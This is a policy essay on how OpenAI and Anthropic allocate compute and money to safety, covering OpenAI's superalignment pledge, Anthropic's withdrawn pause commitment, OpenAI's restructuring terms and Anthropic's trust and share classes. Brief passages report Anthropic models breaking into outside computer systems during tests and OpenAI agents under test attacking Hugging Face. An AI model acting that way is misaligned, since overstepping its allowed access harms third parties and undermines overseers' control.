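A company's reported safety share depends heavily on how it defines safety work. Suppose 100 units of research compute include 3 for work that only safety could justify and 9 for work that makes the model both safer and easier to sell. The safety share is 3% if the company counts only the first kind, 12% if it counts both in full and 7.5% if it counts half of the mixed work. If a rule required at least 10%, management could comply by counting the mixed work in full, without reallocating any compute. It would have good reason to do so, since the mixed work earns back its cost.

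The obvious test is whether the company would have done the work anyway, for profit. A committee can't observe that directly, and managers have an interest in how they answer. The committee could at least require the company to report the two kinds of work separately. The narrow figure would understate safety work and the broad one would overstate it, but the company would find it hard to explain away a fall in the narrow figure. Finke's method has the same weakness, because rounding makes each mixed publication count entirely as safety or not at all.

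### Who divides the compute now

The few public accounts of these decisions, including The Irish Times' report on computing credits at OpenAI, all attribute them to executives. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5 pushed up demand, Altman went further than other chief executives and published a ranking of OpenAI's priorities for the next few months. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by demand from firms that build on OpenAI's models, up to the capacity already set aside for them. Better service for free users came third, and new demand from firms that build on the models came last. He also said that OpenAI would roughly double its compute within five months.

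Research and safety were not on the list. Altman was ranking only groups of users, so the omission doesn't show that research came last, and the list doesn't show how much compute OpenAI had withheld from users. It does show that a chief executive can publish such a ranking without obvious harm to the company. OpenAI later paused new subscriptions to its $200 plan, which fits the same approach because it protected existing customers.

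Anthropic has published no such ranking, but its choices have affected its users. When it announced a new agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it acknowledged that growth in consumer demand had "impacted reliability and performance" for free and paying users, especially at peak hours. In its prospectus, Anthropic says customer demand consistently exceeds the compute available.

In the first half of the year, while shortages kept customers waiting, about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute went to research, training and internal use. Moving a tenth of that to paying customers would have increased the compute serving them by about a quarter, if the chips were interchangeable. Management evidently thought the next models were worth more than the extra sales. The Indian Express reported from the filing that the company considers releasing more capable models essential to attracting customers and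 raising revenue. Research therefore took priority over current users, though much of it was meant to benefit future users and shareholders. Nobody outside the company can say whether safety staff also gained.

At Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the parent company first decides how much revenue and compute the laboratory gets. SpaceX has rented some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own laboratory. An allocation body inside one of these laboratories could divide only what the parent had given the laboratory. It would need a place at the parent company to influence how much that was.

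## Promises of compute and money, and whether they were kept

Executives divide the compute and publish little about how, so outsiders have to rely largely on the companies' promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made public promises about compute, money or pausing development, but in most cases they kept the power to interpret or change those promises.

### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured, and it gave no timetable within the four years. It was also unclear who would receive the compute, because one sentence of the announcement seemed to promise it to the new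 team's effort, while another promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and added that many teams would contribute. OpenAI named nobody who would count the compute or who could object if it did not arrive.

Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. He relied on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the compute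 shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas.

The Superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified in court that she heard at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Kahn's earlier date is probably right because he wrote within days of the event. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

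Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If so, the company's public promise depended on his influence.

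OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold it (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Because the answer was yes, the question about the percentage no longer applied.

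On 1 August, Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced. The 2023 announcement had described work on superintelligence as an addition to existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and other current models. If all safety work now counts, OpenAI could meet part of the pledge with work it was already doing. But Altman also left out the words "secured to date", so he could seem to be promising a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would be far more.

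Whether OpenAI broke the pledge is unclear. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still meet the literal terms. At an even 5% a year, the team would also have received much less than 20% in its first ten months. Kahn's sources make a stronger case that OpenAI treated the team badly, because executives refused its requests without telling it what schedule to expect. Leike's public statement supports their account of the shortage, but not the details.

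### How growth dilutes a fixed amount

The pledge covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the amount does not grow with the company. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 5% a year, 20% a year or most of the compute in the fourth year. The table gives safety's share of total compute under each reading, with the last simplified so that everything arrives in year four. The figures are based on OpenAI having 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its total then tripling every year. The tripling is illustrative, not a measured rate for OpenAI.

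| Year | Total compute | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | 20 units in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If OpenAI spread the pledged compute evenly over four years while its total compute tripled each year, safety's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.2% in the fourth. If total compute only doubled each year, the share would still fall to 0.6%. With tripling, OpenAI would use 4,000 units of compute over the four years. The pledge would give safety 20 of them, while a promise of 20% of all compute would have given it 800, forty times as much.

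A fixed amount still has some value, because 20 units can run the same experiments whatever the company does with the rest. But safety researchers need to study the newest models, and those usually take more compute to run and train. Executives also have a reason to wait, because 20 units would be a fifth of the company's compute in the first year and less than a hundredth in the fourth. By then the company may have released several models that the research could have made safer.

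### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment gave executives a commercial reason to pay for safeguards, but the policy did not reserve any chips or money for safety.

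Anthropic (2026) reports that this partly worked. To meet its standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It put the standard into effect in May 2025, at what it says was a reasonable cost.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause, Semafor reported. Anthropic described the change as separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. One reason it gave was that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, since a model might do well on quick tests of biological knowledge without clearly being able to help make a weapon. It also cited slow government action and a political climate that had turned against regulation. It added that one company alone might be unable to provide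 some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, and gave as an example a finding by the research organisation RAND that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". An executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The uncertainty about thresholds is the weaker argument for dropping the pledge. Anthropic says it had applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases anyway, so the uncertainty made the policy more burdensome but not unworkable. The argument about competitors is more serious, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But a binding promise was supposed to withstand competition, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its word, but it withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels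 at which keeping it would have been hardest.

The new policy replaces the pledge with more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a safety roadmap with non-binding goals and grade its own progress. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. The reviewers can publicly criticise the company's decisions, but Anthropic does not say that they can block any. The company can also still rewrite the rules, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

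Later that year, after its models broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic still paused training in some higher-risk environments for several weeks. It told Axios that the pause was to give it time to install monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Management decided when to stop and when to restart.

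### The engineers Anthropic moved

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff towards security did not follow from any public promise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training new models to helping with security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

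The engineers had started in April, as Fortune (2026) also reported, although Axios reported the move alongside Anthropic's response to the break-ins that the company disclosed in July. Anthropic says its security team led the effort because the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The transfer was temporary, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the company diverted about 38 engineer-years from other work.

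For a few months, management put security and reliability ahead of new products, and users had to wait for features. This is good evidence that a developer can shift resources quickly without a special body telling it to. It is weaker evidence about safety in general, because reliability work mainly helps customers and better security serves the business as well as the public. Anthropic might not have moved 150 engineers so readily to research harms that would mostly fall on outsiders. It did not say how many of the engineers went to each area, how many security staff it had before, or what criteria it set for the engineers' return.

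### Promises of money

The promises of money are much larger, but little of it would pay for safety work inside the companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it ended the cap on its investors' returns, and the OpenAI Foundation received a large shareholding. The foundation announced that it would commit $25 billion, with no deadline, first to health and to AI resilience, which means helping society withstand the risks of AI.

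In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring. At that minimum rate, spending $25 billion would take 25 years. The campaign's September review gives no total for grants paid, so it doesn't show how much of the $1 billion has been spent. The campaign values the foundation's shares at close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to distribute 5% a year, or about $10 billion on that valuation, which is about ten times the OpenAI Foundation's planned minimum.

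Not For Private Gain finds the pace surprising because Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call artificial general intelligence (roughly as capable as a person at most tasks) by the end of 2026. If he is right, grants to prepare for such systems are more useful now than in ten years. But the foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March, and a charity that tried to give away $10 billion with so few people would probably waste much of it. Slow spending is understandable in the foundation's first year, though it would be harder to defend in the third.

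The foundation's directors control the money. As of September, nine of the ten also sat on the company's board, and the foundation still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain warns that such a board may use charitable money for things the company would otherwise have paid for itself. In June the foundation became a founding partner of a programme to help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company funds. A grant that replaces company spending in this way helps shareholders more than the public. The foundation also does no safety research of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that it is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company does the research.

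Anthropic has promised to put 5% or more of its shares into a fund for public benefit, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its share offering, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion, three times OpenAI's commitment. The pledge would shrink the other shareholders' part of the company but would not take chips from any product team. ABC News does not report who will choose the fund's projects, or whether it could pay for safety research at Anthropic, so it is unclear what safety staff or users would receive.

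The founders promised to give away 80% of their personal wealth. For Tom Brown, whose shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, that is about $16 billion. Unless the founders have given up control of the money, each of them decides where it goes and when. They could keep the promise by giving it to safety research or to unrelated causes.

### How the promises compare

To hold a company to a promise of compute or money, an outsider needs to know how much the company promised and how much it has delivered. Someone must also be able to object if the two differ.

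| Promise or action | Defined quantity | Published measure | Body able to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | A percentage of an undisclosed total | None | None named |
| Anthropic's pause | A trigger, with no amount | Risk reports, begun after the pledge ended | No outside body with a veto |
| Anthropic's engineers | About 150, for some months | One statement afterwards | None known |
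| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Yes, without a deadline | Tax returns, after a delay | State attorneys general, with no minimum to enforce |
| Anthropic's 5% of stock | A minimum share | None reported | None reported |
| Founders' 80% of wealth | A share of changing fortunes | None reported | None reported |

The foundation comes closest to passing all three tests, mainly because it is a charity. American charities must publish annual tax returns that list their larger grants, so outsiders can eventually add up what the foundation has paid. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring on conditions and are due to meet the foundation's leaders regularly. None of the conditions listed in Not For Private Gain sets a minimum for grants, so giving little in one year would not by itself breach them.

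OpenAI's compute pledge sounded the most precise, but it failed because no oversight committee could see records that the company probably had. Executives already reviewed the compute budget every quarter. A committee with access to those reviews could have asked in the autumn of 2023 how much of the 20% had reached safety researchers and when the rest would follow. The senators asked a similar question in the summer of 2024, after the safety team had gone, and had to accept the company's word.

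## What OpenAI's founding documents and state agreements provide

OpenAI also has obligations that are harder to revise than a pledge on its website. From 2019 to October 2025, a formula limited how much profit its investors could receive and left the rest to a nonprofit. When OpenAI gave up that formula, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained about twenty commitments in return for not opposing the change. These commitments mostly concern who may overrule the company on safety, and neither they nor the earlier formula set aside any compute.

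### The profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and kept control of it. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft's first investment was $1 billion, so its return on that money was capped at $100 billion, according to *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article in Mint by a scholar of nonprofit accountability. OpenAI has not published the caps for later rounds.

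Let V be the total value the company eventually pays out, and K the most its investors together may receive. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until V exceeds K, and then it gets V − K. A 26% shareholding, which it received in 2025, gives it 0.26 × V whatever the value of V. The cap is better for the nonprofit when V − K is greater than 0.26 × V, which happens once V exceeds K ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 × K.

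Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all of it capped at 100 times. K is then $1 trillion.

| Total value paid out | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.351 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The comparison depends on how likely very large payouts are. If the company had a 90% chance of paying out $1 trillion and a 10% chance of paying out $10 trillion, the cap would be worth $900 billion to the nonprofit on average and the shareholding $494 billion. The shareholding would be worth more only if the chance of the larger payout were below about 4%.

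This example is simplified. Later investors may have accepted lower caps, which would reduce K and lower the break-even point. The example leaves out the nonprofit's small ordinary stake, about 2% according to 2023 press reports, and the extra shares it may now receive. It counts a dollar paid in 2050 as equal to a dollar paid today, which makes the cap look better for the nonprofit than it was, because the nonprofit would have waited longest for its money. It also assumes that the company would be worth the same under either arrangement. OpenAI argued before the restructuring that the new arrangement would let it raise the capital its mission required, and investors had become reluctant to fund it on the old terms. Mint reports that in late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a business without caps. This resembles the drift that Hart and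 Zingales describe, although the pressure came from new investors rather than a takeover bidder.

The cap on investors' returns would not have protected a safety budget, because it limited only what investors took out. Executives could first spend revenue on chips, salaries or lower prices, and a company that reinvests everything never reaches its cap. The nonprofit's control of the business could have helped safety staff more. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes this as management-level control, which means that before October 2025 the nonprofit's board could in principle have set the compute budget. The board is not known to have done so, even when executives refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

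### The stake that replaced it

Under the new structure, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's initial stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The foundation's share had grown during the negotiations; in January 2025, press reports valued the proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates was between 9% and 19% of the company.

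Critics still dispute whether 26% was a fair price. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's view that a sale at market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because the claim it gave up could be worth trillions. The table gives this view some support, but only if K was small compared with what the company might earn, and outsiders don't know K.

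OpenAI says the foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the foundation would get, so outsiders cannot value the warrant. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed, and that this could influence the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when it decides whether a model is ready. Read literally, OpenAI's wording makes the warrant depend on the price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early would earn the foundation nothing extra.

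The foundation's ordinary shares create a more immediate conflict, because the committee that can delay a release belongs to the foundation. The shares are now worth close to $200 billion, so if a delay lowered the share price by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion.

### The commitments to California and Delaware

OpenAI made its commitments to California in a 27 October memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The next day, Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection on nearly the same terms. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

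The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as the foundation keeps the shares. Its own board decides whether to give them up. The company also needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including changing the mission, selling the company or its main assets, and creating new shares that can vote on directors. Neither the annual budget nor contracts for computing capacity are among the six, so the foundation has less formal authority over compute than the nonprofit had before the restructuring. If the foundation dislikes an ordinary budget, it can replace the directors who approved it, much as Anthropic's trustees could.

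Safety and security issues are an exception. Under the mission-only rule, the company's directors must consider only the mission on these issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This goes well beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance interests.

The SSC remains a committee of the foundation. Its authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and from a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

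The clause on resources comes closest to giving the foundation power over the budget. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this is much stronger than a veto, because the foundation doesn't have to choose between the company's offer and a poor default.

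The clause mentions AI models and employees but not chips. Its wording is open-ended, so the foundation could plausibly use it to obtain compute and staff for its own tests of OpenAI's models. It would be hard to read the clause as covering the company's own safety research, because the resources must support the foundation's work. The foundation does not seem to have used the clause much so far. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company and rated compliance with the clause "potentially noncompliant". The agreement that puts the clause into practice is not public.

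The remaining commitments mainly give the states information. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in its own right to appoint directors. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain notes that Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to publish such reports.

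California can use the notice period to hire experts at the foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives it no veto, so if it objects, it has to go to court. None of the notice requirements would apply if the company halved its spending on safety research.

### Who can remove whom

On paper, the company's staff answer to its executives and board, and the foundation's SSC monitors both. The committee answers to the foundation's board, which the attorneys general supervise because the foundation is a charity.

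| Who | Answers to | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and executives | Company board | The board, for the chief executive; managers, for other staff |
| Company directors | Foundation and shareholders | The foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
| SSC members | Foundation board | Presumably the foundation's board, as with other board committees |
| Foundation directors | Attorneys general, for their duty to the mission | Nobody outside the foundation under these agreements, though the states can sue |

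Shareholders may remove no more than a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, and the foundation appoints the replacements, according to Not For Private Gain. If every share has one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must support it. On the October 2025 figures, that would require Microsoft's support. A determined group of investors could still harass directors who spent heavily on safety by trying to remove them.

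The larger weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the foundation votes on removing a company director, nine of the eleven voters also sit on the company's board. If a simple majority of six is enough, the two directors who serve only the foundation need four of the other nine to join them. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. That may help a director who confuses the two roles, but it will do little for one who approved a budget at the company and must then judge it for the foundation.

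The SSC gets its information mostly through management. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information those directors regularly receive and anything else they get about safety and security. The memorandum does not give staff a right to take complaints to the SSC. If executives settle the quarterly compute budget among themselves and give the board only a total, the chair sees only that total unless he asks for more.

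### Whether a safety budget is a safety issue

Suppose OpenAI's executives want to cut the chips for safety research from 5 units to 3 and use the other 2 to serve paying customers. If this is a "safety and security issue", the company's directors may not consider the revenue, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can probably block the cut. If it is an ordinary business decision, directors may weigh the revenue against the loss to safety, and the SSC has no say until a model comes up for review.

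OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the contract and the 2024 resolution, which would show what the SSC may approve. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to give the attorney general a copy of the contract, so if OpenAI has complied, the attorney general can already read the relevant wording.

The memorandum's text offers some support for a broad reading. The mission-only rule covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise" and lists the SSC's decisions among them, which suggests that the category is wider than those decisions. The SSC oversees safety "processes and practices" in developing models as well as releasing them, and a testing process needs enough chips to work well. A narrow reading would also be easy to exploit, because directors could deprive safety research of resources for commercial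 reasons and still follow the mission-only rule when responding to whatever the remaining staff found.

But the broad reading is hard to limit. Safety staff cannot use a chip that is serving customers. If this were enough to make the chip's use a safety issue, directors could never consider shareholders when they set a budget, and the company would in effect be a nonprofit again. Neither state seems to have intended that. The SSC's approval right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and what is publicly known of that practice concerns the release of models. The list of six decisions that need the foundation's approval also supports a narrower reading, because it includes large financial decisions but not budgets.

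An intermediate reading fits the text best. Directors would first decide, without regard to shareholders, what resources the company needs to develop its models safely, and would then divide the rest on ordinary business grounds. The proposed cut would be a safety issue only if it left the company with less than safety required. This would turn the mission-only rule into a minimum budget, but the agreements contain no method for setting it. A court choosing among these readings might well prefer one that covers the resources for testing a particular model and excludes research with no clear link to any release.

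Even the broad reading would not guarantee more compute for safety. It excludes shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and executives could argue that cheap or free access to ChatGPT does that. The rule therefore helps safety staff against shareholders much more than against users. Executives could also justify commercial decisions as serving the mission, by arguing that revenue pays for the research it requires. A director who wanted to resist would have to judge whether that argument was sincere.

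Mint reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return for 2024. But the memorandum ties the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as including safe development and distribution. The change looks bad, but it probably does not alter what directors must consider.

No court is known to have interpreted the mission-only rule, and the most prominent case against OpenAI may be decided without interpreting it. In November 2026 California sued both the foundation and the company after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which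 is close to what the rule forbids. But its caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It may be easier to prove that OpenAI endangered the public than to prove what its directors considered when making decisions. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

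### OpenAI's defence and its critics

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI claims that the restructuring preserves "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It argues that commercial success and the mission advance together because the company and the foundation share one mission, and that the foundation's wealth now grows with the company. The argument has some merit. Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades and received nothing, but with shares it has been able to plan large grants immediately. The new structure has also attracted capital. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the agreement, according to Mint.

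The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) likewise claims that the concessions ensure "safety will be prioritized". They do give safety priority over shareholders in a defined group of decisions, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether that group includes the decisions about money and chips.

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, but still considered it contrary to the charitable mission. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in everything the company did. Now the mission comes first only on safety and security, and the campaign regrets that this does not explicitly cover lobbying, for example. The nonprofit also lost its exclusive right to govern any artificial general intelligence OpenAI builds.

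OpenAI retained its charter, in which it promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the charter's claim that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". If OpenAI honoured the promise to stop and assist, it would redirect far more compute than any safety budget. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it is not.

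The directors' business interests bear more directly on compute. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, about two months after the memorandum. According to the review, evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. These shareholdings do not establish that the contract was bad or that any of the three influenced it improperly. But a contract of that size commits money for years, and none of the safety clauses would have brought it before the SSC.

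The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides which ones qualify. Not For Private Gain reports that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. As customers, they may side with users over shareholders when compute is short, but they have less obvious reason to side with safety research.

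### The annual report, the second director and a share offering

Two commitments fell due around the first anniversary of the restructuring, in late October 2026. OpenAI met one of them some weeks early, on 9 September, when the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second director, after Kolter, to serve on its board but not the company's. Christiano also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

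Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses his appointment as the bare minimum, which is true in numbers, but someone who knows how safety research uses compute is better placed than most directors to notice when a budget is too small for the work.

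The other commitment was the company's first annual report. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and none was publicly known by mid-November. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but doesn't give a date for the first or specify figures to include. OpenAI could therefore argue that a report on its first full year may come somewhat after the year ends. The campaign listed eight topics that the report should cover, including the resources the company has given the SSC but not the share of compute that goes to safety. A report could therefore satisfy the campaign and still omit that share.

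Sacra reports that OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company aimed to list by 2027, and that Altman cited safety concerns when he ruled out 2026. Issuing new shares in a listing would dilute the foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 20%, other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director against the foundation's wishes, down from 90%. Removal might not become easier in practice, though, because thousands of small shareholders are harder to organise than a few large investors.

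The foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake and would continue after a listing as long as it kept its Class N shares. The SSC's approval right is less secure because it rests on a contract between the company and the foundation, which have mostly the same directors. California would promptly receive a copy of any material amendment to the contract, and advance notice if the amendment materially changed the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the state's consent. A listing would at least bring quarterly accounts, though these, like Anthropic's, could show what OpenAI spends on compute without showing how much of it goes to safety.

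## What Anthropic's trust and share classes provide

OpenAI's foundation loses money if its own safety committee delays a release and the share price falls. Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict by letting trustees with no financial stake choose most of its directors. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also created a single share that lets its seven founders outvote all other shareholders on general matters. Between them, the trustees and founders can elect every director, but neither the trustees' role nor the founders' share gives them a direct say over how the company uses its chips.

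### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic presented the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 as a response to externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot negotiate with an AI developer or charge it for the risks it creates. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may weigh those risks, but they answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

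The LTBT is a purpose trust, which means its trustees serve a stated aim instead of managing property for particular beneficiaries, as trustees usually do. Its aim is the same as the company's. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, so if the trustees neglected their task, the company they oversee and its investors would be best placed to complain.

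The trust is designed to have five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Short terms make trustees reassess one another often, but also let a majority drop a dissenting colleague within a year.

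The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and thought a young company worked better with fewer parties involved in its decisions.

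The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives two examples from the company's charter: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the shares. Neither example covers a budget. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but it does not give them a veto.

### Five classes of shares

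Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its offering, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Eight days later the finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) lists sale prices of about $90 and $92, so the shares had lost much of their first-day gain but were still above the offer price.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

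| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, with one share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

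The founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share's number of votes adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total. Class F carries about 1,004 votes if the Class A shares carry 1,000, and about 2,008 if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares. Anthropic can therefore sell more shares to raise money for chips without weakening the founders' control.

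Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can usually direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need more than four votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders.

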